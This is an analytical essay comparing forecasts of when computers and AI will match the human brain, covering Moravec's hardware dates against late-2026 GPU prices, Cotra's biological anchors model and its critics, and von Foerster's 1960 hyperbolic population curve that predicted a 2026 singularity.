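Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* gives different dates for computers at different prices. He put the brain at 10¹³ operations per second, and expected $10 million supercomputers to reach that speed before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers to reach it by 2030. A ten-thousandfold drop in price takes 13.3 halvings, and he allowed about 20 years for it, or 18 months per halving. His forecast is cited as both "2010" and "2030" because people are quoting different prices.

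| Forecast | Brain estimate, per second | Price | Doubling time | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million | About 18 months | Before 2010 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 | About 18 months | By 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 | 12 months or slightly more | 2020s |
| Moravec, 2009 | 10¹⁴ | A home computer | 18 to 27 months | 2029 to 2039 |
| Grace, 2015, with Moravec's brain estimate | 3 × 10¹³ | $100 an hour | 14 months | 2009 |
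| Grace, 2015, with Kurzweil's | 10¹⁶ | $100 an hour | 14 months | 2019 |
| Grace, 2015, with Sandberg and Bostrom's | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ | $100 an hour | 14 months | 2027 to 2055 |

Between 1988 and 1998 Moravec raised his brain estimate tenfold, which alone would have delayed the desktop date by about five years. He also assumed a shorter doubling time, which roughly cancelled out that delay. His brain estimate then stayed at 100 million MIPS, so the delay in his 2009 forecast comes entirely from the trend.

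Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ is a hundred times Moravec's 1998 figure, a gap of 6.6 doublings. From Moravec's starting point, a desktop computer would reach it in 2024 if computing power doubled every year, or in 2037 if it doubled every 18 months. A forecaster with a much higher brain estimate than Moravec's could therefore still agree with him about the decade by expecting chips to improve faster.

Grace reached her early dates mainly by accepting a higher price. In 2015 she calculated that hardware matching Moravec's estimate for the brain cost about $3 an hour to run. Assuming that prices fell about tenfold every four years, she concluded that it had become cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009. She thought someone would build an AI once the hardware cost about $1 million, because a machine that lasts three years and replaces a $50-an-hour worker around the clock should be worth about that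 much. She could not see why anyone would wait for a $1,000 machine, which costs only 16 cents an hour if used 40 hours a week for three years.

She was right on this point. Moravec had watched the budgets of AI laboratories shrink, from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to personal computers in the 1990s, and he assumed that AI would have to wait for cheap hardware. Spending has since risen, and data from the research group Epoch AI show that buyers spent about $60 billion on the AI chips it tracks in the last quarter of 2025. A $1,000 threshold now indicates when individuals can afford the hardware, not when companies can start work.

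Since her estimate, however, prices have fallen tenfold about every six years, slower than the four years in her trend. At late-2026 graphics-card prices, hardware for the same 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s costs about 4 cents an hour over three years, excluding electricity and the rest of the computer. At her rate, it would cost less than half a cent an hour.

In Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, the choice of trend alone moves one forecast by 23 years. They estimated when $1 million would buy the 10¹⁸ FLOP/s needed to simulate a brain's individual firing neurons, and got 2019 by extending the trend for supercomputers and 2042 by extending the trend for ordinary retail computers. The 2019 date was wrong, since even at the lowest precision that current chips offer, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s costs more than $2 million in graphics cards alone.

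### Desktop hardware in late 2026

The table compares NVIDIA's top consumer graphics card, the GeForce RTX 5090, with the next card down and the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer that NVIDIA sells for running AI models. The speeds are theoretical peaks in FLOP/s.

| | RTX 5090 | RTX 5080 | DGX Spark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch price | $1,999 | $999 | $3,999 |
| Price in October or November 2026 | $6,599 | $2,000 | $6,995 |
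| Speed with 32-bit numbers | 1.05 × 10¹⁴ | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 3.1 × 10¹³ |
| Speed with 16-bit numbers | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | – |
| Speed with 8-bit numbers | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | – |
| Speed with 4-bit numbers | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Memory | 32 GB | 16 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,792 GB/s | 960 GB/s | 273 GB/s |

Chips run faster at lower precision, so a single machine can have several speeds. NVIDIA advertises the DGX Spark at up to 1 petaflop, or 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. According to a footnote in NVIDIA's *DGX Spark datasheet*, this is a theoretical figure for 4-bit numbers using "sparsity", which means the chip skips some of the zeros in a network. Sparsity doubles the rated speed of NVIDIA's graphics cards of the same generation, so the table lists half the advertised figure for the Spark. According to the hardware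 seller Exxact, the same machine delivers 31 trillion FLOP/s at 32 bits, about a thirtieth of the advertised speed.

The table's speeds for the graphics cards also exclude sparsity. NVIDIA publishes two speeds for some 16-bit and 8-bit calculations, and the table uses the slower one, which applies when the chip adds up its results with 32-bit precision.

Prices have changed almost as much as specifications. The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX "Blackwell" GPUs* gave launch prices of $1,999 for the RTX 5090 and $999 for the RTX 5080 in January 2025. By the start of September 2026, the RTX 5090 cost $5,090, according to TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026). In mid-November, the cheapest one at the retailer Newegg was $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* (2026). The RTX 5080 had reached $2,000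 in late October, according to Stockton's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (2026).

A shortage of memory chips is one cause. In its *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement*, NVIDIA blamed the shortage when it raised the price of the DGX Spark to $4,699 in February. In October the company introduced a version with half the memory to limit further increases. Even that version costs $4,999, and the price of the original rose to $6,995, according to Funk (2026) in *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*.

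### Which brain estimates the hardware has reached

The RTX 5080 gives the most speed per dollar of the three machines. The next table shows the cost of matching several brain estimates with RTX 5080 cards at $2,000 each. It counts fractions of a card and ignores the rest of the computer, so the real costs would be higher.

| Brain estimate, FLOP/s | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
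| 10¹³ (Carlsmith's low end) | $360 | $180 | $90 | $20 |
| 3 × 10¹³ (Moravec, converted from MIPS) | $1,070 | $530 | $270 | $70 |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec, one FLOP per instruction) | $3,600 | $1,800 | $890 | $220 |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's central estimate) | $36,000 | $18,000 | $8,900 | $2,200 |
| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) | $360,000 | $180,000 | $89,000 | $22,000 |
| 10¹⁷ (Carlsmith's high end) | $3.6 million | $1.8 million | $890,000 | $220,000 |

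These figures are in 2026 dollars. Consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1997, so Moravec's $1,000 is about $2,000 today.

A budget of $1,000 now buys enough hardware to match the low end of Carlsmith's range at every precision, in either 1997 or 2026 dollars. It also buys enough to match Moravec's 10¹⁴ at 16 bits and below in 1997 dollars, but only at 8 bits and below in 2026 dollars. At 32 bits, the cards needed to match Moravec's figure cost about 1.8 times the budget in 1997 dollars and 3.6 times in 2026 dollars. If Moravec's MIPS are instead converted to 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, $1,000 in 1997 dollars is enough at any precision.

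The cards come close to Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ only at 4 bits and in 1997 dollars. Four bits can represent only 16 values, and Carlsmith guessed that a synapse needs about 8 bits. Reaching 10¹⁵ at 8 bits would cost about $8,900 in 2026. Kurzweil's figure and everything above it remain far beyond a $1,000 budget. At Grace's threshold of $1 million, however, hardware has already reached 10¹⁶ at every precision and 10¹⁷ at 8 bits or fewer.

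On speed, Moravec's forecast was right to within a factor of four on the least favourable reading, and three years of the 2020s remain. A single RTX 5090 runs at 1.05 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers. At its launch price of $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1997 money, it met his threshold almost exactly. Its price has since more than tripled, so it no longer does. His average pace also held up reasonably well. From 100 MIPS in 1997 to the RTX 5080 in October 2026, the 32-bit speed available for $1,000 in 1997 money doubled about every 19 months, the same as Nordhaus's average for 1940 to 2001.

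This verdict is generous to Moravec in one respect, because it counts the rated speed of graphics cards, while his MIPS described general-purpose computers. A graphics card reaches its rated speed only when it can do thousands of similar calculations at once. Moravec made a similar distinction for Deep Blue, which he rated at only a thousand MIPS for anything but chess. Graphics cards are much more versatile than chess chips, and they are well suited to simulating many neurons in parallel, but a program full of step-by-step decisions would run at a small fraction of the speeds in the table.

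### Memory and bandwidth

Moravec's forecast covered memory as well as speed, and desktop computers still have far less memory than it called for. He put the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times less. The DGX Spark has the cheapest memory of the three machines, but holding 100 terabytes would still take about 780 of them, which would cost $5.5 million.

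The shortfall arises because Moravec assumed a steady ratio of about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, which no longer holds. The RTX 5090 has about one byte for every 3,300 FLOP/s. Moravec mentioned exceptions such as video processors, which are very fast relative to their memory, and graphics cards descend from that kind of machine.

Bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, is also a tighter limit than peak speed. If a program had to fetch one byte for each signal at a synapse, Carlsmith's signal counts imply that it would need to read 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ bytes per second. The RTX 5090 can move 1.8 × 10¹², which is about 6 to 560 times too slow, and the DGX Spark is six or seven times slower still. AI companies ease this problem by serving many users at once, so that the chip can use each number it fetches for all of them. A single simulated brain could not share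 data among users this way. A more compact program might need much less memory traffic, but it might also need much less arithmetic.

A desktop computer that can actually run a brain-sized network, rather than just match the brain's speed on its specification sheet, should therefore arrive later than the speed formula predicts.

### Dates still ahead

Epoch AI's most recent trend covers the chips that companies buy for data centres. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, the performance bought by the average dollar spent on them grew by 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). Price-performance hardly rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's newest generation. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found slower growth, with price-performance doubling every 2.46 years for graphics processors in general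 and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning.

The next table applies the newer trend to the RTX 5080, using 16-bit numbers and a budget of $2,000 in 2026 money, about the same as Moravec's $1,000 after inflation.

| Brain estimate, FLOP/s | Doubling every 1.4 years | Every 1.7 years | Every 2.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 2031 | 2032 | 2034 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2036 | 2038 | 2042 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2041 | 2044 | 2049 |
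| 10¹⁸ | 2045 | 2049 | 2057 |

With 8-bit numbers, each date comes one doubling sooner. The brain estimate now matters much more than the trend. Raising it from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ delays the date by about 11 years at the central doubling time, while varying the trend across its whole confidence interval changes the date for 10¹⁵ by only three years.

These dates look too early for a home buyer because Epoch AI's data include chips that Google and Amazon get from their manufacturing partners at close to cost. The data also end just before the price rises of 2026, and consumer price-performance has fallen since. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which compares the cheapest cards in stock in ten countries, found that prices had risen 35% in three months. The RTX 5090's increase from $1,999 to $6,599 has cancelled 1.7 doublings in price-performance, or nearly three years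 of progress at Epoch AI's rate.

Prices may keep rising for a while. NVIDIA has told customers that its AI systems will cost over 15% more from early 2027, according to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026). If the shortage ends and the RTX 5080 returns to its $999 launch price, every date in the table becomes earlier by one doubling time, and a desktop budget would reach Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ around 2030 or 2031. If prices instead double again before the trend resumes, it would reach that figure in about 2034, plus however long the rise lasts.

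## From brain-sized computing to a date for human-level AI

A computer as fast as the brain still needs software that can do what people do. AI developers now produce such software by training, which means running a neural network on an enormous number of examples and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training takes a total number of operations (FLOP), whereas brain estimates are speeds (FLOP/s), so a forecaster has to decide how long the training lasts to convert one to the other. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and age 32. A forecaster who treats evolution as part of the brain's training gets about 10⁴¹.

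Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft for Open Philanthropy, presents the best-known model for turning such totals into a date. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. This is close to human-level AI, but it is defined by its effect on the world rather than by a list of abilities. The model estimates the year in which a project could afford the computation to train such an AI, and treats that year as the arrival date because it assumes computation is the scarcest ingredient. Epoch AI, in a guide to the model, defends this assumption partly on the grounds that many successful methods were decades old and became competitive only when researchers got more computing power.

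### How much computation the training takes

Cotra used six "biological anchors", which are guesses at the training computation based on the brain, the genome or evolution. The three she trusted most share a formula:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × number of data points

A subjective second is the time in which an AI processes as much material as a person does in one second, such as three or four words of text. Cotra set the computation per subjective second at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for the cruder designs of 2020.

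Horizon length is roughly how much the AI has to do before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word, at most the length of a call for a customer-service agent, and could be months or years for the ability to pick up new skills. Cotra found everything from one second to several years plausible and called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

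The number of data points an AI needs grows with its parameter count raised to a power of about 0.8. Cotra estimated from the ratios in existing networks that an AI of this size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

For example, with a horizon of 30,000 subjective seconds, or about eight hours, each data point requires 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. With one data point per parameter, training requires 9 × 10³⁴ FLOP, about three times Cotra's median for horizons of that order.

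| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes by age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
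| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

The medians come from Epoch AI's guide and the weights from Cotra's own text. (The guide swaps the weights for short and long horizons.)

Cotra raised the lifetime anchor from 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ FLOP partly because engineers' designs are usually much less efficient than nature's. DeepMind had already used about 10²³ FLOP, at a cost of around $1 million, to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra also argued that if that much computation or slightly more could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have produced it. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and lowered the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

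To estimate evolution's total computation, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestral creatures were alive at any time and that each computed about as much as a nematode worm. By that measure, AlphaStar's entire training equals less than one second of evolution, which would make it about as capable as a primitive jellyfish. Cotra took such comparisons as evidence that evolution's total is more than enough to produce transformative AI. She still left a 10% chance that more is needed, and assumed that transformative AI would then not arrive this century. The chance of arrival by 2100 in her model therefore cannot exceed 90%.

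The three horizon anchors magnify errors in the brain estimate. An AI that does more computation per second also has more parameters and so needs more training data. A tenfold increase in the brain estimate therefore raises the computation needed for training about 60-fold.

### When a project can afford it

Cotra then projected three trends. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that differed by anchor. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold improvement. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

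Multiplying these trends gives the growth of effective compute, the computation in the largest training run adjusted for the quality of its algorithms. With Cotra's settings for the years after 2025, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year.

The model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She also published conservative and aggressive settings. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* (Grilo and Holm, 2022) lists the chance by 2036 as 2% with the conservative settings, 18% with her best guesses and 45% with the aggressive ones. Reasonable people could choose any of the three, so the model's main output already depended heavily on that choice. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040.

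### Two corrections

Cotra's trends continue at the same pace however capable AI becomes. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) added the possibility that AI speeds up research on chips and algorithms before it can do everything people do. Davidson's full report for Open Philanthropy defines effective compute as the product of software quality, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent, so faster progress in any of them brings the date closer. Davidson's best guess was that human-level AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. At 3.6-fold growth a year, developers would need about seven years to make up that difference without AI's help, and less if AI does part of the work. Later models centre on this feedback.

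According to Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Davidson's addition moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's measurements into Davidson's model and got about 2030.

According to Alexander, measured effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold growth the models had assumed. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the difference on a logarithmic scale. Cotra and Davidson expected algorithmic efficiency to grow 1.3-fold a year, but it grew threefold. Most of the rest of the difference came from longer training runs, which both models had left out. The forecasts of spending and chip prices were close.

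The time needed to close a gap is inversely proportional to the logarithm of annual growth. A gap that takes 23 years to close at 3.6-fold annual growth therefore takes about 12 years at 10.7-fold (23 × log 3.6 ÷ log 10.7). Counting from 2020, this moves Davidson's date from 2043 to 2032.

The same calculation gives a date for each anchor. The next table starts from the roughly 10²³ FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020 and assumes steady growth with no limits on spending or algorithms.

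| Anchor | 2.5-fold a year | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2033 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2043 | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2045 | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2049 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2055 | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2065 | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra's published median fits the 2.5-fold column better than the 3.6-fold one, so Alexander's figure may understate the error in her long-run growth rate.

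Alexander argues that the choice of anchor matters little compared with the growth rate. The table only partly supports this. At 3.6-fold growth, moving from the short to the long horizon delays the date by nine years, while correcting the growth rate brings the medium-horizon date forward by ten. The choice of anchor matters much less when growth is fast. At 10.7-fold growth, dates based on requirements that differ by a factor of ten trillion all fall within 12 years of each other.

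The later dates in the right-hand column depend on growth that may not last. Crox expected that from about 2030 each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for its next generation of AI, and included a slowdown in the recalculation.

Faster growth also explains only part of the move to 2030. In Crox's version of Davidson's model, the new growth rates alone brought full automation of the economy forward from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from lowering the effective compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Crox calculated the new requirement from a judgement that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. With both changes, Crox's scenarios ran from 2026 to 2035. Crox's 2030 is weak evidence that the biological anchors were right, because the 2.5% replaced the brain as the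 basis for the requirement and had little measurement behind it.

### Why the algorithm forecast was too low

Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They rebuilt six leading image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet, the best network of 2012. The 2019 network needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the computation required halved about every 16 months.

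Cotra then slowed the rate to one halving every two to three years. She reasoned that image recognition has a clear benchmark that researchers can work on directly, whereas nobody had yet trained a transformative AI, so progress towards one would have to come as a by-product of other work. She added that such progress might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this input than on any other.

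A threefold annual gain means a halving about every seven and a half months. If Cotra had used the 16-month figure unchanged, she would have projected algorithms improving 1.7-fold a year instead of about 1.3-fold, removing roughly a third of the error. The rest of the error came from the benchmark. Alexander reports that later research found rates of algorithmic progress differing by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had already made the simplest savings on it. The most advanced systems still had plenty of room for improvement.

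This also makes "algorithmic progress" less well defined than growth in computing power. It measures how much computation a new method saves on a chosen task, but if the task is hard enough, an old method may fail however much computation it gets, so the saving has no definite size. Yudkowsky made a similar argument against Cotra. He argued that if algorithms merely double in efficiency every few years, researchers using only 2017 methods should be able to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice the computation. Cotra's defenders replied that the rate was an average and that some tasks improve much faster. That reply is reasonable, but it means that the rate for one task cannot simply stand in for the rate for another, and Cotra's use of AlexNet required that it could.

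### Whether the brain constrains the date at all

Yudkowsky objected mainly to the method rather than to any single input. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay discussed in Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), he argued that the brain's computation is no better than its energy use as a guide to when human-level AI will arrive. Nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can run on the brain's 20 watts, because computers use energy differently from brains, and they use computation differently too.

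Yudkowsky argued that the amount of computation an AI needs depends on how well its builders understand intelligence. With a poor understanding, they might need far more than the brain uses. With a good one they could use less, because a chip can perform billions of steps a second one after another, while the brain has to do vast numbers of things at once because its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. Since nobody knows how understanding will grow, he concluded that nobody can predict the year of human-level AI from a graph of computing power. He expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, probably well before 2050. He had also given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

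Defenders of the model replied that they used it to set rough limits, not to describe how AI would really be built. If developers could one day afford even the evolution anchor, they would already have spent decades working with ever larger computers, so it would be surprising if they had not found a cheaper method. They also pointed out that the brain's computation and the efficiency of AI relative to the brain are both uncertain, and that learning more about one is useful even if the other stays unknown.

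The reply shows that facts about the brain are relevant to the forecast, but they constrain it only weakly. Cotra's anchors run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹, and she weighted them by judgement. Someone who accepted every fact about the brain in her report could still choose weights that moved the median date by a decade or more.

In his retrospective, Alexander gives each side partial credit. He thinks that no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky predicted has appeared, and that progress has come mostly from more computation and better algorithms, as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky also reasoned that AI would come early either because current methods succeeded quickly or because researchers found better ones, and Alexander thinks the first has happened.

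Critics of the retrospective answered that an important shift began in 2024, when developers started improving results by letting models reason at length before answering, which uses extra computation each time the model runs. Each earlier GPT generation had used about a hundred times as much training computation as the last. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4, yet progress sped up. Alexander had counted this as a kink in the trend but considered it too small to explain the forecasting model's error. Others agreed, because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. Either way, a forecasting model that tracks only training computation leaves out a source of progress that turned out to matter.

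Alexander also defended averaging the anchors, arguing that the high and low ones roughly cancel, so keeping only the medium horizon would barely change the result. The critics objected that averaging helps when several noisy methods measure the same quantity, but that including an implausible guess adds nothing, and the evolution anchor depends mostly on worms. Alexander is right about the median, but his argument doesn't support the early and late ends of the forecast, which come mostly from the low and high anchors.

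Evidence about horizon length is also harder to interpret than the retrospective suggests. Alexander treats the short-horizon anchor as refuted because measurements by the evaluation group METR show that AI can already do tasks that take people seconds or even hours, yet it is still not transformative. But METR measures the length of the tasks a finished system can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon is the length of the tasks developers have to train it on. If systems that learn mainly by predicting the next word can do hours of work, that supports the short-horizon anchor. Developers now also train models by trial and error on longer tasks, so it is hard to say how much each kind of training contributes.

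### One or two inputs decide the result

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist accepted the model's structure but objected that most of it had no effect on the forecast. On this view, Cotra's long analysis rested on the assumption that Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips, would continue. If it does, computation eventually becomes cheap enough for any anchor, so the details of the anchors matter little. Nostalgebraist added, almost in passing, that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that Cotra "spent time on the wrong things".

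Moore's law turned out to have little effect on the forecast date. If the price of computation had not fallen at all since 2020, and everything else had grown as measured, the medium-horizon date in the table would move only from 2031 to 2033. This uses the 49% annual improvement that Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025. The aside about algorithms was correct, since changing the assumed rate of algorithmic progress from 1.3-fold to threefold a year moves the same date from 2041 to about 2032.

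Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that a technical fault made the range of dates in Cotra's model too narrow. Cotra gave the training requirement a wide probability distribution but entered the rates of algorithmic progress and price decline as single numbers, so the model treated its most important input as exactly known. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Hobbhahn also expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed, though he had two more years of data.

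Users can change every input, so the spreadsheet can also produce very different dates for different people. Some have entered forecasts from a tournament. Kokotajlo recalls replacing Cotra's values with ones he believed and getting a median of about 2030, years before Crox did. Yudkowsky responded that if the same method gives 2030 or 2050 equally well, its users should admit that they start from an intuition and look for inputs to match. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuition, although he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. Anyone can check the growth rates against new data within a year or two, which limits this somewhat, but nobody can measure the training requirement until someone has trained the AI.

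## Singularity dates from long-run growth curves

Some forecasters base their dates on history rather than on the brain or the cost of training an AI. They fit a curve to thousands of years of world population or economic output, extend it, and look for the year when it shoots upward. The best-known date from this method was 13 November 2026.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double, so it can become enormous but stays finite in every year. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes ten years, the second five, the third two and a half, and so on, the total time approaches 20 years. The quantity therefore doubles infinitely many times within 20 years and becomes infinite at the end of that period.

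One equation covers both cases:

dN/dt = kN^(1+e)

Here N is the size of the population, k is a constant and e is an exponent (not the number 2.718). Dividing by N gives the growth rate, kN^e. If e is zero, the growth rate is always k and growth is exponential. If e is positive, the growth rate rises as the population does. Integrating from a starting size N₀ at time zero gives:

N^(−e) = N₀^(−e) − ekt

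As N becomes infinite, the left side falls to zero. The right side reaches zero at the blow-up time:

t* = N₀^(−e) ÷ (ek) = 1 ÷ (e × g)

where g = kN₀^e is the growth rate at the start. With e = 1 and growth of 2% a year, the blow-up is 50 years away. With e = 0.5 it is 100 years away. Any positive e produces a finite date, however small it is.

### The forecast for 2026

In *Doomsday*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, applied this equation to the human population. They argued that people are an exception to biologists' usual assumption that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Because people communicate, they can form coalitions until humanity acts like a single player in a game against nature, so a larger population might grow faster.

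They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that this curve fitted best:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The power of 0.99 equals 1/e, so e is about 1.01. The estimates typically differed from the curve by 7%. In 1960 the curve's growth rate was 1.48% a year, and 1 ÷ (1.01 × 0.0148) gives a blow-up 67 years later.

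The decimal in 2026.87 corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen called the exact day a joke, according to *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). The stated error on the 2026.87 estimate was 5.5 years either way, or May 2021 to May 2032.

| Start of year | Population from the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
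| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 1999 | 6.6 billion | 6.0 billion |
| 2022 | 37 billion | 8.0 billion |
| 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion |

The actual figures for 1960 and 1999 come from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001), and the 1990 figure is interpolated between that paper's dates for populations of 5 and 6 billion. The 2022 figure comes from *News just in* (Hart, 2026), and the latest figure comes from *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

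The formula did well for three decades: it was about 7% too low for 1960 and 5% too low for 1990. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it began to lose accuracy around 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, reports that population was still above the formula's figure in 1994. The two accounts differ little, because the formula's figure and the real population were both near 5.6 billion then.

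After that the formula failed completely. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that under the formula the population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The formula gives about 1.4 trillion people for 1 October 2026. Even at the late end of its stated margin of error, with the blow-up in May 2032 and the other numbers unchanged, it gives 29 billion people for the start of 2026.

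Von Foerster and colleagues thought the forecast was becoming more reliable over time. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But they measured these errors against their own predicted date of 2026, so the exercise showed only that the curve had kept its shape for a thousand years. That is weaker evidence that the curve would keep its shape for another 66 years.

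### Why the curve stopped fitting

Johansen and Sornette summarise an explanation for the curve that the economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993. He assumed that people live at subsistence level, so any gain in output feeds more people instead of making them richer. He also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something useful, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. The population's growth rate is then proportional to its size, which is the equation above with e = 1. Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years and found that it roughly held.

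The first assumption stopped holding when people became richer and had fewer children. Annual population growth peaked at about 2.1% around 1970. According to Hart, births per 1,000 people have fallen from 32 in 1960 to 16 now, and the average woman has 2.2 children, down from five. The population doubled from 2 to 4 billion in 48 years and from 4 to 8 billion in another 48, so its growth over that century was no longer hyperbolic.

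Economists give several reasons for the fall in births. One is that technology raised the value of education, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, argues that modern life makes childlessness cheap and a third child more expensive. No one could have predicted these changes from two thousand years of population totals.

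Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the formula but unfair to the paper, whose subtitle makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for two millennia. In the last section, von Foerster and his coauthors call for a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism for holding the population steady, which they say would mean halving the birth rate and cutting the average family to just over two children. Both have since happened, though mostly without the taxes and legislation they mention.

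The economist Javier Birchenall looked back at the forecast in *Science* in 2026. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, reports that Birchenall credits the paper with a modelling innovation and some successful predictions before it finally failed. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, thinks this misses the joke. He says von Foerster wanted to show that extrapolation fails for systems that regulate themselves, and to urge people to act before finite resources forced them to. Von Foerster's paper supports the second point better than the first. It describes population control as extraordinarily difficult and predicts "with considerable confidence" that technology will keep feeding a growing population for at least three more generations.

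### Later fits

Johansen and Sornette extended the method to economic data. They used United Nations population figures up to 1998, estimates of world output over the same two thousand years, and stock indices, including a reconstruction of the Dow Jones back to 1790. A simple hyperbolic curve for population put the singularity in 2078. They then added waves that become shorter as the date approaches, which fitted the data better and gave 2056, with a second solution at 2079. They arrived at 2052, give or take ten years, by adding and removing data points. That margin accounts for changes to the data but not for the choice of curve, and their results of 2078 and 2079 fall outside it.

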